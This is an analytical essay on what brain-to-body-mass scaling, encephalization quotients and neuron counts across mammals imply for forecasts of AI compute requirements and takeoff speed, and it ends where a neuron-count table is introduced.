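# What brain size across species implies for forecasts of returns to AI compute

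## The claim that an AI without a body gets more from its compute

Animals with large bodies tend to have large brains, but they are not correspondingly clever. The African elephant is the usual example. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports that one adult male's brain weighed 4.6 kilograms, about three times as much as a human brain. Elephants have long memories, but *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals* places them below chimpanzees at using tools and recognising themselves in a mirror, even though a chimpanzee's brain is less than a third the size of a human's.

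An old explanation for why large animals have large brains is that much of the brain serves the body, and a large body has more skin to sense with and more muscle to move. Some writers on artificial intelligence argue that, if so, a language model, which has no skin or muscle, should reach the same level of thought with less computation, or gain more from each addition to it. Whether this is right matters to forecasters because some of them use the brain's computation as a "biological anchor" to estimate how much computation advanced AI will need. Some arguments about how abruptly AI will overtake people also draw on the brains of animals.

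### Neurons, synapses and FLOP

A neuron is a cell that collects signals from other neurons and fires a brief electrical pulse when they excite it enough. A synapse is the junction through which one neuron's pulse acts on another. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons and, very roughly, 100 trillion synapses. Learning changes the strength of synapses, much as training changes the numerical weights (the parameters) of an artificial neural network.

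The cerebral cortex is the brain's outer layer, folded in large mammals, and handles much of perception, language and planning. The cerebellum sits at the back of the brain, beneath the cortex, and consists mostly of very small, densely packed neurons. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues note that it exchanges signals with the whole cortex and contributes to cognition, in addition to coordinating movement, the role textbooks long described.

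Engineers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, estimates the brain's computation in FLOP by treating each firing of a synapse as roughly one multiplication and one addition. If 100 trillion synapses each fire between 1 and 100 times a second, the brain performs the equivalent of 10^14 to 10^16 FLOP per second, similar to one H100, a chip that AI companies used widely at the time. This is running compute, the rate at which a finished system computes. Training compute is the total used for learning, which for the brain comes to 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP over the about one billion seconds a person lives before the age of 30.

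Both ranges span a factor of a hundred. A correction for the body that halved the estimate would therefore be small compared with the existing uncertainty, but a hundredfold correction would be as large as either range.

A power law has the form y = a·x^b. When the exponent b is below 1, y grows more slowly than x. Zoologists fit such a law to brain mass and body mass across species, and a common estimate of the exponent for mammals is two-thirds. SAPIENS's *How Human Smarts Evolved* gives the example of a dachshund, which weighs about 27 times as much as a squirrel and has a brain 9 times as large, matching the predicted 27^(2/3) = 9. Other pairs fit less well. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* gives an exponent of about three-quarters and illustrates it with the muskrat, which is 38 times as heavy as a mouse and has a brain about 8 times as big, though an exact three-quarters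 law would predict 15.

### The sensory-input post

*Are big brains for processing sensory input?*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, gives a compact version of the inference from animal brains to AI. The author starts with the elephant and rules out other explanations for big brains. A bigger brain does not have to send stronger currents to bigger muscles, because nerves only carry signals, and they signal a harder contraction by firing more often. A thicker skull would protect against injury more efficiently than a bigger brain. Fine control of movement cannot explain the blue whale, which has a gigantic brain and hardly any limbs. The author is left with sensory input as the explanation. A larger animal can collect more sensory data and feed the tissue that processes it, and experience in machine learning shows that processing a stream of images takes a lot of computation.

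The author concludes that human beings are nowhere near the greatest intelligence that biology permits, since it may be possible to trade some high-resolution sensing for general cognitive power. A reader then drew the consequence for AI. The default guess for the processing power needed to replicate human intelligence is about a brain's worth, but if the post is correct the figure should be "a lot less", particularly for text-based systems like the GPT models. (Another reader asked whether blind people should then be cleverer, which is a question for studies within one species.)

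Part of the post's evidence was mistaken. The author had placed the brain's smell-processing region in the cerebellum and pointed to the elephant's giant cerebellum as support, since elephants have an extraordinary sense of smell. A commenter objected that the region is not in the cerebellum. The author agreed, said they had misread "cerebrum" as "cerebellum", and added a note to the post.

The elephant's cerebellum may still support a weaker version of the claim. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found that it holds 97.5% of the elephant's 257 billion neurons, or about 45 for every neuron in the cortex, compared with an average of about 4 in other mammals. They suggest that the extra neurons process signals from the trunk or from the very low-pitched calls that elephants exchange. *Larger brains and relatively smaller cerebella in Asian elephants* also raises the trunk, which contains about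 90,000 separate bundles of muscle fibre, as a possible cause. If that is right, an elephant devotes a great many neurons to its body. But the elephant is an outlier among mammals in this respect, so it is weak evidence about why large mammals in general have large brains.

The argument by elimination is also shaky, because the list of candidate explanations was short. One commenter proposed that whales need their brains to remember a huge three-dimensional ocean where the food keeps moving. Another suggested that large animals simply have less efficient brains, because a wasteful brain is less of a burden on a big body and natural selection has had less reason to remove the waste. The second suggestion is more damaging to the claim about AI, because if the extra tissue in a large brain is waste, it isn't doing bodily work that an AI could skip.

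### Four premises

Written out in full, the argument has four premises, and different kinds of evidence bear on each.

1. Overhead: the brain mass that a power law predicts for an animal's body mass is the part that runs the body.
2. Surplus: brain mass beyond that prediction produces cognition.
3. No body: an AI has no such overhead.
4. Efficiency: an AI therefore gets more ability from each unit of compute than a brain does.

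The overhead premise is more than a century old. Eugène Dubois, the Dutch anatomist who excavated the first *Homo erectus* fossils on Java in the 1890s, wanted to infer the creature's intelligence from little more than its estimated brain size and body weight. According to SAPIENS, he reasoned that a bigger animal needs more neurons just to run its larger body, and that these extra neurons add nothing to its intelligence. A cow's brain, for example, is at least 200 times as large as a rat's, yet the cow seems no smarter.

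Dubois's correlation between brain mass and body mass does not show what the extra brain tissue does. An elephant has as many limbs as a mouse, and sauropod dinosaurs moved far heavier bodies with tiny brains. A large brain may also hold less machinery per gram. The elephant's cortex has twice the mass of the human cortex but, by the count of Herculano-Houzel and colleagues, only 5.6 billion neurons against 16.3 billion. If so, there is no large overhead to explain, at least in the cortex, because the extra mass did not add capacity. Neuron counts can test this, as can anatomical surveys of whether the regions serving sensation and movement are the ones that expand with the body.

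The surplus premise is the basis of the encephalization quotient, an animal's brain mass divided by the mass expected for its body. Scientific American describes the surplus as a "neural reserve" left over after the brain has handled its routine tasks. The argument about AI requires an amount of surplus, in grams, neurons or FLOP, but the quotient is a ratio, and the two measures can rank species differently. The elephant's quotient is about 1.3, so some 3.5 of its brain's 4.6 kilograms would be overhead and 1.1 kilograms surplus. A human brain of 1.5 kilograms with a quotient of 7.5 has a surplus of 1.3 kilograms, slightly more than the elephant's. A chimpanzee, with a quotient of at most 2.5 and a brain under half a kilogram, has a surplus of less than 300 grams. Ranking by surplus mass therefore puts elephants far above chimpanzees, which conflicts with the evidence from tool use and mirror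 tests. The quotient puts those two species in the right order, but it does not give an amount that could be subtracted from an AI's compute budget.

Tests of cognition across many species can show whether the quotient predicts performance better than other measures do. The main alternative is the number of neurons in the cortex, unadjusted for body size. According to the essay *Neurons And Intelligence*, ranking animals by this number matches intuitions about which are cleverer "really beautifully", for birds as well as primates. Comparisons within a species also help, because body size varies much less within a species than between species.

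An AI literally has no body, but thinking may still depend on machinery that evolved for bodies. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, wrote in 1988 that deliberate reasoning is "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and works only because much older sensorimotor knowledge supports it. He nevertheless thought abstract reasoning would be easy to build. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* uses the same observation to challenge that conclusion, suggesting that there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a system could learn without the rest. If so, some of the brain tissue counted as overhead also supports thinking. The strong form of this worry is hard to defend, because language models have learned a great deal of reasoning largely from text and without controlling a body. However, the people who wrote the text did have bodies, so a model that learns from it may benefit indirectly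 from their sensory experience.

An AI can also have overheads. A system that interprets video or steers a robot has to do sensory and motor work, and even a pure text model uses capacity to memorise facts in dozens of languages. How much less overhead an AI has than a brain depends on the job.

The efficiency premise also depends on the usually unstated assumption that the AI's algorithms are about as good as the brain's. Erdil argued at the end of 2024 that the brain had better algorithms for many tasks, because leading AI systems still fell short of people on those tasks despite matching or exceeding the brain in compute and using far more data. An AI with no bodily overhead could therefore still get less from each FLOP. The only way to settle this is to measure how much compute people and machines use to reach the same performance.

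### Level effects and slope effects

People draw two conclusions from the argument, and they are easy to run together. One is that human-level AI needs less compute than a brain's worth. The other is that AI improves faster than brains do as compute grows. A simple model keeps them apart. Suppose that ability C rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute F:

C = c + k·log10(F)

Each tenfold increase in compute then adds k units of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of such units. It combines scores on 38 tests to put 179 AI models on one scale, where the March 2023 version of GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65.

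If brains of every size use the same share s of their compute to run the body, an AI without that overhead can do with compute F what a brain does with F/(1 − s). The AI's line of ability against log compute therefore has the same slope, k, but is higher by k·log10(1/(1 − s)). This is a level effect, a one-time reduction in the compute needed for a given ability, so it changes when AI would reach that ability. If developers multiplied their training compute by ten every two years, avoiding a 90% overhead would bring human-level AI forward by two years, and avoiding a 50% overhead by about seven months.

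The size of the level effect depends heavily on what counts as overhead. Taken literally, a human quotient of 7.5 means that the body accounts for 1/7.5 of the brain, or 13%. Removing that share cuts the compute requirement by a factor of only 1.15, which is negligible next to a hundredfold uncertainty. *The scale of the brain vs machine learning* (2022) gets a much larger saving another way. The two classic language areas take up about 3 of the roughly 50 regions on a standard map of the cortex, or 6%, and the essay estimates that they contain 400 to 700 million neurons with 1,000 synapses each. (Six per cent of 16 billion cortical neurons is closer to one billion, but the estimate is only meant to be accurate to within about a factor of ten.) That makes 400 to 700 billion synapses, close to the 540 billion parameters of PaLM, a large Google language model of the time.

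Comparing a model with 6% of the cortex instead of all of it reduces the benchmark about 17-fold. Most of that reduction comes from giving the model a narrower job, not from its lack of a body. The other 94% includes the regions for planning, memory and abstract thought, and the essay acknowledges that logic and long-term consistency probably depend on them.

A slope effect is a change in k, the ability added by each tenfold increase in compute. It affects takeoff speed, which is how fast AI goes from modest economic usefulness to matching and passing people at nearly all cognitive work. If those two points are 2 units of ability apart, getting from the first to the second takes four orders of magnitude of compute when k is 0.5 and two when k is 1. A level effect moves both points earlier by the same amount, so the distance between them doesn't change.

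Having no body gives an AI a steeper slope than animals only if bodily overhead takes a growing share of the brain as brains get larger. A constant share leaves the slope unchanged, as the formula shows, and a fixed amount of overhead makes the animal's slope steeper. If a brain has 100 units of compute and 90 serve the body, doubling the brain while the body stays the same leaves 110 units for thought instead of 10. That is an elevenfold gain, while an AI with no overhead only doubles what it has. The share could grow across species, where brains often grew because bodies did. Returns to brain size would then look poorer among animals than they would be in a system that scaled up without a body. That correction matters for a forecaster who takes the slope from animals, but an AI's own slope can be measured directly, and no AI trained so far has had a body.

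Slope effects do exist in AI, but they come from something other than the lack of a body. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that some improvements in training methods save proportionally more compute at larger scales. One example is the switch from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer, which today's language models use. Developers at the frontier gained efficiency by factors in the tens of thousands, while builders of small models gained far less. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) contrasts two ways of modeling algorithmic progress. In the conventional model, capability is A·T, the quality of the algorithms times training compute, so better algorithms have a pure level effect. In an extreme alternative, better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to exploit them, and capability can never exceed T². Along that ceiling,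 a tenfold increase in compute multiplies capability by a hundred, compared with ten in the conventional model. Telling the two models apart requires measurements at several scales, as does testing any claim that the lack of a body changes the slope.

An AI's lack of a body can also matter to the argument without either effect. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023, Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the prospects of advanced AI, said that whales have large brains partly because their bodies are large, but he mainly emphasized what animals give up for a large brain. A human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, which then cannot go to muscle or to fighting disease, and a long childhood of learning is worthless if a predator kills the animal before it can use what it learned. AI developers face none of these trade-offs. On this account, lacking a body makes compute easier to add but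 doesn't change what each unit of it achieves.

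## Brain mass and body mass across species

Zoologists estimate how much brain a body uses up by fitting a line to measurements of many species. They plot the logarithm of each species' brain mass against the logarithm of its body mass. Taking logarithms turns the power law y = a·x^b, where y is brain mass and x is body mass, into log y = log a + b·log x, which is a straight line with slope b. Regression then finds the line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points. Snell first described such a power law in 1891, according to *Effect of temperature and glia in brain size enlargement*.

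Logarithmic axes fit shrews and whales on one chart, but they also make large differences look small. Mammals span about eight orders of magnitude in body mass, so a species can have a brain half or twice the predicted mass and still appear close to the regression line. Closely related species, such as squirrels, are also not independent observations, so recent studies include the evolutionary tree in the regression.

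### Two-thirds or three-quarters

Harry Jerison, the neuroscientist who devised the encephalization quotient (EQ) in the late 1960s, chose its exponent of 2/3 on theoretical grounds. *Digitized endocasts and brains* (Jerison, Early and colleagues, 2025) still fixes the exponent at 2/3 instead of estimating it from data, on the grounds that the brain turns information about a three-dimensional body into a two-dimensional map. If an animal doubles in length and keeps its shape, its mass goes up eightfold and its skin area fourfold. A brain that gives each patch of skin its own patch of tissue would also grow fourfold, which matches an exponent of 2/3 because 8^(2/3) = 4.

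Later estimates of the exponent for mammals were closer to 3/4. Robert Martin noticed that basal metabolic rate, the energy an animal burns at rest, rises with body mass by the same exponent. According to *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes*, Martin inferred that the energy a mother can pass to her embryo limits the size of its brain. On his account, a larger body provides more energy to build a brain, whereas Jerison had explained the earlier exponent by arguing that a larger body gives the brain more to do.

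### Working out the quotient

Jerison's formula for the expected brain of a mammal, with both masses in grams, is:

expected brain = 0.12 × (body mass)^(2/3)

A person weighing 65 kilograms (65,000 grams) has an expected brain mass of 0.12 × 65,000^(2/3), or about 194 grams. The actual brain weighs about 1,350 grams, so the EQ is 1,350/194, or just under 7. (Jerison and colleagues get 6.72 for a 70-kilogram human with a brain of 1,370 millilitres.) A 5,000-kilogram elephant has an expected brain mass of about 3,500 grams and an actual brain mass of about 4,700 grams, so its EQ is 1.3.

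These values depend heavily on the exponent. Suppose the line still passes through the same 1-kilogram animal, with its expected brain of 12 grams, but has a slope of 3/4. The elephant's expected brain is then about 7,100 grams, and its EQ falls to 0.66. Its brain goes from more than a kilogram above the expected mass to more than two kilograms below it. The person's EQ drops to 4.9.

EQ also depends on the comparison group. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* gives humans an EQ of seven relative to mammals in general but only three relative to other primates. Taken literally, these figures would mean that a seventh of the human brain runs the body in the first case and a third in the second. EQ also changes with a person's weight, falling from 7.0 to 5.8 if they go from 65 to 85 kilograms.

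According to *The pattern of brain-size change in the early evolution of cetaceans*, the encephalization quotient (EQ) rests on the overhead premise, that a body of a given mass needs a given amount of brain. But the expected brain mass comes from a regression line through the middle of the data, so many species fall below it. Jerison and colleagues list a Kodiak bear with an EQ of 0.52. If a body needed the expected brain mass, this bear would have only about half the brain it needs.

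Fossils give more extreme cases. *Barylambda*, a mammal that lived about 56 million years ago, had an estimated body mass of 620 kilograms and a brain of 98 millilitres, where the formula predicts about 870 grams. Body masses of extinct animals are rough estimates, but this one would have to be too high by a factor of more than twenty for the animal to fit the formula. The expected brain size is therefore an average, not a minimum. The brain mass needed to run the body could instead be estimated from a lower line along the bottom edge of the data, but this overhead would then be much smaller, only about 20 grams for a person at *Barylambda*'s level.

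### Mice and ants

When brain mass scales as body mass to a power below 1, smaller animals have larger brains relative to their bodies. With an exponent of 2/3, the expected ratio of brain to body mass varies as body mass to the power −1/3. Jerison's formula gives a ratio of 0.07% for an elephant, 0.3% for a person and 4.4% for a 20-gram mouse. A real mouse's ratio is lower than predicted, at about 1 to 40, which roughly matches the actual human ratio.

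Insects have even higher ratios of brain mass to body mass. Carleton University's *Brawn over brains* reports that an ant's brain can make up nearly 15% of its body mass, and Eukaryote Writes Blog's *Small animals have enormous brains for their size* gives a ratio of about 1 in 6 for insects. The blog also estimates that a kilogram of ants, or 300,000 of them, has as many neurons as a person. A reader objected that many unconnected small brains are not comparable to one large brain. Nobody takes the ratio as a sign that ants are cleverer than people, so researchers wanted a different measure, the encephalization quotient.

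The mammalian formula breaks down for animals as small as ants. It assigns an ant weighing about 3.3 milligrams a brain of 2.7 milligrams, or about 80% of its body. Real insects have much smaller brains. Scientific American notes that a honeybee navigates mazes and landscapes with a brain of about a milligram. Controlling six legs, wings and a pair of compound eyes evidently takes little brain tissue in absolute terms, at least when the neurons are tiny.

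### A curve instead of a line

The debate over 2/3 and 3/4 assumed that one exponent holds for mammals of every size. Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024), in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, tested that assumption on 1,504 species. They added a squared term to the regression, so that log brain mass could follow a curve:

log y = c + b·log x + d·(log x)²

If d were zero, the result would be the usual straight line. The estimate of d is −0.019, so the curve flattens as bodies get larger. With base-10 logarithms, this means the exponent falls by about 0.04 with each tenfold increase in body mass. Brain mass changes about 44% less with body mass in the largest mammals than in the smallest.

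The rival model gave each major group of mammals, such as primates, rodents or bats, its own straight line. Venditti and colleagues compared this model with the single curve using a Bayes factor, a measure of how much better one model accounts for the data than another, where anything above 2 counts as support. The Bayes factor was about 156 in favor of the single curve. The curve also held when they allowed for variation among individuals of the same species, and they found no significant differences in it between the groups.

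A single curve accounts for several anomalies that researchers had explained separately. Orders of mammals with larger bodies tended to have shallower slopes (correlation −0.63), as expected if each order covers a different part of one curve, and this made the orders seem to follow different scaling rules. Many large animals also had a low EQ, because a straight line rises above the curve at large body masses and so overpredicts their brain mass.

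The "taxon-level problem" is that the slope relating brain mass to body mass is shallow when researchers compare closely related species and steeper when they compare distant ones. Direct tests did not find the lag proposed by an old explanation, in which bodies evolve quickly and brains take time to catch up. Venditti and colleagues instead attribute the pattern to mammals' tendency to become larger over evolutionary time. Distant relatives are separated by branches that reach further back, where this growth has had a stronger effect, so a straight line fitted to them is steeper.

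The curve counts against both classic theories. If shape stays the same, skin area grows as the two-thirds power of body mass in shrews and whales alike, so the brain's map of the skin doesn't explain why the exponent falls. Venditti and colleagues also tested whether energy explains the curve. In 572 species, metabolic rate helped predict brain size beyond body mass alone, but the curve remained. In 104 species, they tested a measure of wiring, the average shortest path between points in the brain's network. It did not help predict brain size, and the curve remained. In the University of Reading's *Brain size riddle solved as humans exceed evolution trend* (2024), co-author Joanna Baker describes a "curious ceiling" and leaves its cause open.

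"Ceiling" overstates what the data show. If the exponent starts at around 0.66 and falls by 44%, it is still near 0.37 in the largest whales, where doubling body mass is associated with about 30% more brain mass.

### Lineages with their own slopes

Smaers, Rothman and colleagues (2021), in *The evolution of mammalian brain size*, fitted straight lines to data from 1,311 living and 107 extinct species, using a method that locates the points in the evolutionary tree where the relationship between brain mass and body mass changed. They found 30 groups with distinct lines. The ancestral mammalian slope was 0.51, well below 2/3. Great apes and pinnipeds (seals, sea lions and walruses) had slopes of 0.23, while hominins, the human branch of the apes, had a slope of 1.10.

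Venditti and colleagues argue that differences of this kind mostly come from fitting straight lines to different parts of a single curve. That probably holds for much of the variation, but it can't explain the difference between apes and hominins. The two groups have similar average body sizes, so they sit on the same part of any curve, yet the hominin slope is almost five times the ape slope. These estimates are imprecise because they come from 7 great apes and 11 hominins, and the hominin slope could plausibly be anywhere from 0.74 to 1.46. The tests also compared the curve only with separate lines for ten large groups, not with lines for all 30 of the earlier groups.

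Under either description, Smaers and colleagues are right that a species can acquire a high or low EQ because its body mass changed. Toothed whales gained their high EQ partly by shrinking, with body mass falling faster than brain mass. In dolphins and hominins, brains grew while bodies got smaller. Elephants became much heavier, while their brains grew even faster than the ancestral slope would predict.

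In pinnipeds, by contrast, the slope is 0.23, so a tenfold heavier pinniped has a brain only 1.7 times as large, where Jerison's exponent predicts 4.6 times. Its EQ is therefore lower by a factor of 2.7, and someone who knew only its EQ might conclude that selection had favoured a smaller brain. Smaers and colleagues attribute the pattern to the move into water, which let body sizes spread out while brain sizes stayed in a narrower range. The pattern is also hard to reconcile with the view that a body of a given size requires a given amount of brain, because these animals added a great deal of skin and muscle with very little extra brain.

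They compare a polar bear with a California sea lion. By their figures, the two have similar body masses and the bear's brain is twice as large, so the bear has a much higher EQ. But relative to the regions for basic bodily and sensory functions, the sea lion has 3.6 times as much tissue as the bear in regions associated with higher cognition. If that is right, most of the bear's extra brain tissue is not in those higher-cognition regions. Cognitive tests on polar bears are scarce, so the comparison rests mainly on anatomy.

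*Why big brains?* raises a related concern, that EQ may partly reflect recent changes in body size. It cites evidence that brain size lags behind body size in carnivores but not in primates, though the curve may explain even the carnivore result. EQ can still describe how far a species departs from a chosen line, but there is little reason to treat it as a measure of spare brain, even leaving aside whether it predicts test performance.

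### Why large bodies come with large brains

Karbowski writes in *Towards comparative theoretical neuroanatomy of the cerebral cortex* that the origin of the exponent is unknown. Possible bodily causes are sensing, movement, and the work of keeping a larger body's internal state in balance. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* uses the name "somatic factor hypothesis" for the idea that such work takes up brain capacity, and derives the prediction that if two species have equally large brains, the one with the smaller body should have the cognitive advantage. This work counts as overhead in the argument about AI because a system with no body could leave it out.

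Reptiles are the main difficulty for the view that larger animals have larger brains because larger bodies take more brain tissue to run. *Effect of temperature and glia in brain size enlargement* reports that mammals and birds have brains 5 to 50 times as heavy as those of reptiles, fish and amphibians of similar body mass. A crocodile must also control muscles, process signals from its skin and regulate its body, but it does this with a fraction of the brain mass of a similarly sized mammal. Brain mass may rise more slowly than body mass because receptors thin out as skin expands, and warm-blooded animals may need more brain tissue because they move more and sense more finely. If so, the amount of brain tissue needed to run a body depends partly on how the animal lives, and body mass alone can't predict it.

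If energy sets the baseline, as Martin thought, a large animal has extra brain because its mother had the energy to build it. The animal can use that extra brain for anything, including thought, so it isn't overhead. The evidence for this view is mixed. *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* reports that a mother's metabolic rate does not predict the size of her newborn's brain. Birds don't fit the view well either, because species whose chicks hatch well developed have bigger brains at hatching but relatively smaller ones as adults.

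The matching exponents were also something of a coincidence. *Global and regional brain metabolic scaling and its functional consequences* finds that a brain's energy use grows as its mass to the power 0.86, so a brain twice as heavy uses about 1.8 times the energy. Since brain mass grows as body mass to the power 0.75, brain energy use grows as body mass to the power of about 0.65 (0.86 × 0.75), rather than the 0.75 that Martin's reasoning required. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* concludes that none of the three main energy hypotheses holds across mammals in general, although Martin's does reasonably well for apes and humans.

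Larger animals may also have larger brains because the same developmental processes enlarge both brain and body. Selection for a bigger body would then produce a bigger brain, whether or not the body needs it. Smaers and colleagues interpret changes in the brain-body slope between lineages as evidence of changes in the mechanisms that regulate growth. *Parental investment and body temperature explain encephalization in vertebrates* predicts that species whose parents can produce larger newborns will have larger adult brains. Brain tissue that an animal has for these reasons is not reserved for running the body, and it might do something useful or very little.

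The remaining possibility is that large animals can get by with less efficient brains, as a commenter on the sensory-input post suggested. The energy figures partly support this. If brain energy use grows as body mass to the power 0.65 and whole-body energy use as the power 0.75, the brain's share falls by a little more than half from a 1-kilogram mammal to a 5,000-kilogram elephant, so there is less selection pressure to shrink the elephant's brain. But weaker selection should leave the largest animals with bigger brains than the line predicts, and the curve bends toward smaller ones. Their brains could still be inefficient in having larger cells and sparser neurons, which would have to be checked with cell counts.

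The somatic explanation is therefore the only one under which the baseline represents work that an AI could skip. Several of these causes probably operate together, and a regression of brain mass on body mass can't separate them, because each would give large animals large brains.

### Did brains reach a ceiling?

Some writers on AI instead argue from the largest brains that extra neurons eventually stop being useful, perhaps because large networks run into diminishing returns. Whales, elephants and humans evolved big brains separately, and these writers say all three levelled off at roughly 100 to 200 billion neurons. They reason that a blue whale could carry trillions with almost no extra burden relative to its enormous body, so evolution would have added more neurons if they were still useful.

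The convergence is weaker than it sounds. BioNumbers' *Number of neurons in the central nervous system of whales and elephants* traces the figure of 200 billion to a 1988 review, which gives only a lower bound for the two groups, "well over 200 billion." Herculano-Houzel and colleagues later found that an elephant has three times as many neurons as a person overall but only a third as many in the cortex. Brain mass doesn't converge either. A sperm whale's brain weighs about 8 kilograms, more than five times as much as a person's.

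Signal delay and wiring are physical reasons to expect diminishing returns, and they don't depend on the convergence. Signals take more than 100 times as long to cross an elephant's brain as a honeybee's, according to Scientific American. If every one of U processing units connected directly to every other, the brain would need U(U − 1) connections, so ten times the units would require about a hundred times the wiring. Real brains avoid this by connecting each unit to only a small fraction of the others, but wiring still takes up a larger share of larger brains. *Evolution of the human brain* reports that white matter, the long-range cabling, takes up about 22% of a 100 cm³ monkey brain and a third of a human one. By extrapolation, it would fill about half of a 3,000 cm³ primate brain.

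The review calculates from this trend that processing capacity peaks at a brain volume of about 3,500 cubic centimetres. In the model, the cortex and its wiring crowd out the rest of the brain beyond that size, so the parts beneath the cortex start to shrink. The calculation extrapolates to primates that have never existed and assumes that evolution would keep to the same design. Even if it is right, it can't explain why human brains stopped at about 1,350 cubic centimetres, well under half the supposed limit. By the review's estimate, heat and energy supply wouldn't limit brain size until brains were at least ten times their present size.

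Primate evolution shows little sign of a limit on brain size. Venditti and colleagues found that relative brain mass in primates rose for more than 55 million years, and that on the branch leading to humans it changed at 23 times the background rate for mammals. Jerison and colleagues found that the neocortex's share of the brain's surface levelled off at about 80%, but they found no such plateau in brain size itself.

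The relationship between brain mass and body mass curves in birds as it does in mammals. Venditti and colleagues fitted the curve to 1,182 bird species, and it again described the data better than separate straight lines. If diminishing returns to brain size caused the bend, it should appear at similar brain sizes in both groups. But the largest birds have brains far smaller than ours, well below the sizes at which long wires should become a serious problem, so the bend seems to go with large bodies rather than large brains.

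The disadvantages of larger brains, and weak selection for them, explain at least as well why brain size stopped increasing where it did. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* calculates that a brain 100 times as large uses 50 times the energy, while a body 100 times as large needs only 31 times as much. *Evolution of the human brain* reports that larger brains in primates are associated with single births, slower maturation and a lower rate of reproduction. The extra energy for a larger brain would matter little to a blue whale, but a longer childhood might be a significant disadvantage.

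Selection also favors traits that lead to more surviving offspring, which may not include greater intelligence. A baleen whale filters small prey from the water and may gain little from being cleverer, even if a larger brain would make it so. Smaers and colleagues found that baleen whales keep the same relationship between brain and body size as their relatives on land, though they have largely escaped the limits on size that land animals face. Their brains seem to have been under no particular pressure to change. This doesn't rule out diminishing returns, since no one has measured what a whale would gain from more neurons. Slow childhoods and little use for cleverness would keep a whale's brain from evolving to be larger, but they wouldn't affect what a larger AI model can do.

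## Neuron and synapse counts

Brain mass is a poor guide to what a brain can compute, because some species, such as the elephant, can have far fewer neurons per gram of brain tissue than others. Researchers had few reliable counts to compare until 2005, when the neuroscientists Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent published a faster way of counting neurons, the isotropic fractionator.

### How to count neurons

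The method relies on each neuron having a single nucleus, the compartment that holds its DNA. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, used it on a small baleen whale with a 2.7-kilogram brain. They cut the right half of the cortex into 148 blocks and ground each one in detergent, which broke up the cells but left the nuclei whole. They then added a dye that makes DNA glow, shook the liquid to spread the nuclei evenly, and counted the nuclei in four tiny samples under a microscope. They multiplied the average density of nuclei by the volume of liquid to get the number of cells in the block.

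To tell neurons from other cells, the researchers added an antibody that attaches to NeuN, a protein found in the nuclei of most neurons, and checked at least 500 nuclei from each block. If a block has 100 million nuclei and 5% of them carry the protein, it has 5 million neurons. The researchers then doubled the total for the right half to get the figure for the whole brain.

The older method, stereology, keeps the tissue intact. Researchers cut the brain into thin sections, count the neurons inside small frames at random positions, and multiply the resulting density by the volume of the region. The main difficulty is getting a representative sample. In the minke whale's cortex, density ranged from 1,177 to 4,510 neurons per milligram of grey matter, so a few frames could easily give a misleading average, whereas shaking a suspension evens out these differences.

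The fractionator has its own weaknesses. *Layer-specific cellular composition of mouse primary somatosensory and human temporal cortex* warns that grinding can damage nuclei, which lowers the count, and that sorting the cells depends entirely on the stain. *Total Number Is Important* adds that the method destroys all information about how cells fit together and works only for regions that can be cut out accurately. Even so, *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number in chimpanzee primary visual cortex* (2014) reports similar results from suspensions and sections of one animal's brain.

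Even the human neuron count is less certain than the often-repeated figure of 86 billion suggests. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) traces that figure to just four male brains, and calculates that they are consistent with a true average of 73 to 99 billion. A second team used the same method on the brains of five elderly women and got an average of 67 billion. Nobody has satisfactorily explained the difference. For the cortex alone, *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion. Errors of this size matter little when comparing species whose neuron counts differ tenfold.

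### Primate and rodent scaling rules

Larger-brained rodent species have larger neurons, so fewer fit into each gram, while primate neurons stay almost the same size as brains get larger. Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas (2014), in *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, inferred this from the density of neurons in 41 species. The brain's other cells vary little in size, so a lower density of neurons means that each neuron, including its branches, takes up more room. They found that cortex mass grows as the number of cortical neurons to the power 1.09 in primates and 1.69 in the other mammals they studied. A cortex with ten times the neurons is therefore about 12 times as heavy in a primate and 49 times as heavy in another mammal.

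Herculano-Houzel (2011) reports in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* that the number of neurons per gram of whole brain scales as brain mass to the power −0.367 in rodents and −0.123 in primates. The total number of neurons is this density times brain mass, so it grows as brain mass to the power 0.633 in rodents and 0.877 in primates.

These exponents make it possible to work out how many neurons each kind of animal would have in a brain of human size, 1,509 grams. A rat has 200 million neurons in a brain of 1.8 grams, and the human brain is 837 times as heavy:

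200 million × 837^0.633 ≈ 14 billion neurons

A macaque monkey has 6.4 billion neurons in 87 grams, and the human brain is 17.3 times as heavy:

6.4 billion × 17.3^0.877 ≈ 78 billion neurons

The human count of 86 billion neurons is close to what primate scaling predicts and about six times what rodent scaling predicts. The rodent prediction extrapolates far beyond the data, since the capybara, the largest living rodent, has only about 1.5 billion neurons. Individual species can also deviate from their group's scaling. According to Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, raccoons have twice as many neurons as expected for their brain mass, and the one brown bear examined had a quarter of the expected number in its cortex.

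Doubling brain mass brings 84% more neurons in primates but only 55% more in rodents. This difference matters when estimating the slope of ability against brain size from animals. If ability seems to rise little with brain size, part of the reason may be that larger brains have fewer neurons per gram. This has no counterpart in AI systems, because developers measure their compute directly.

### Counts for large and small brains

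The table gives neuron counts for several animals that feature in arguments about brain size. Where no count exists, it gives an estimate from a scaling rule.

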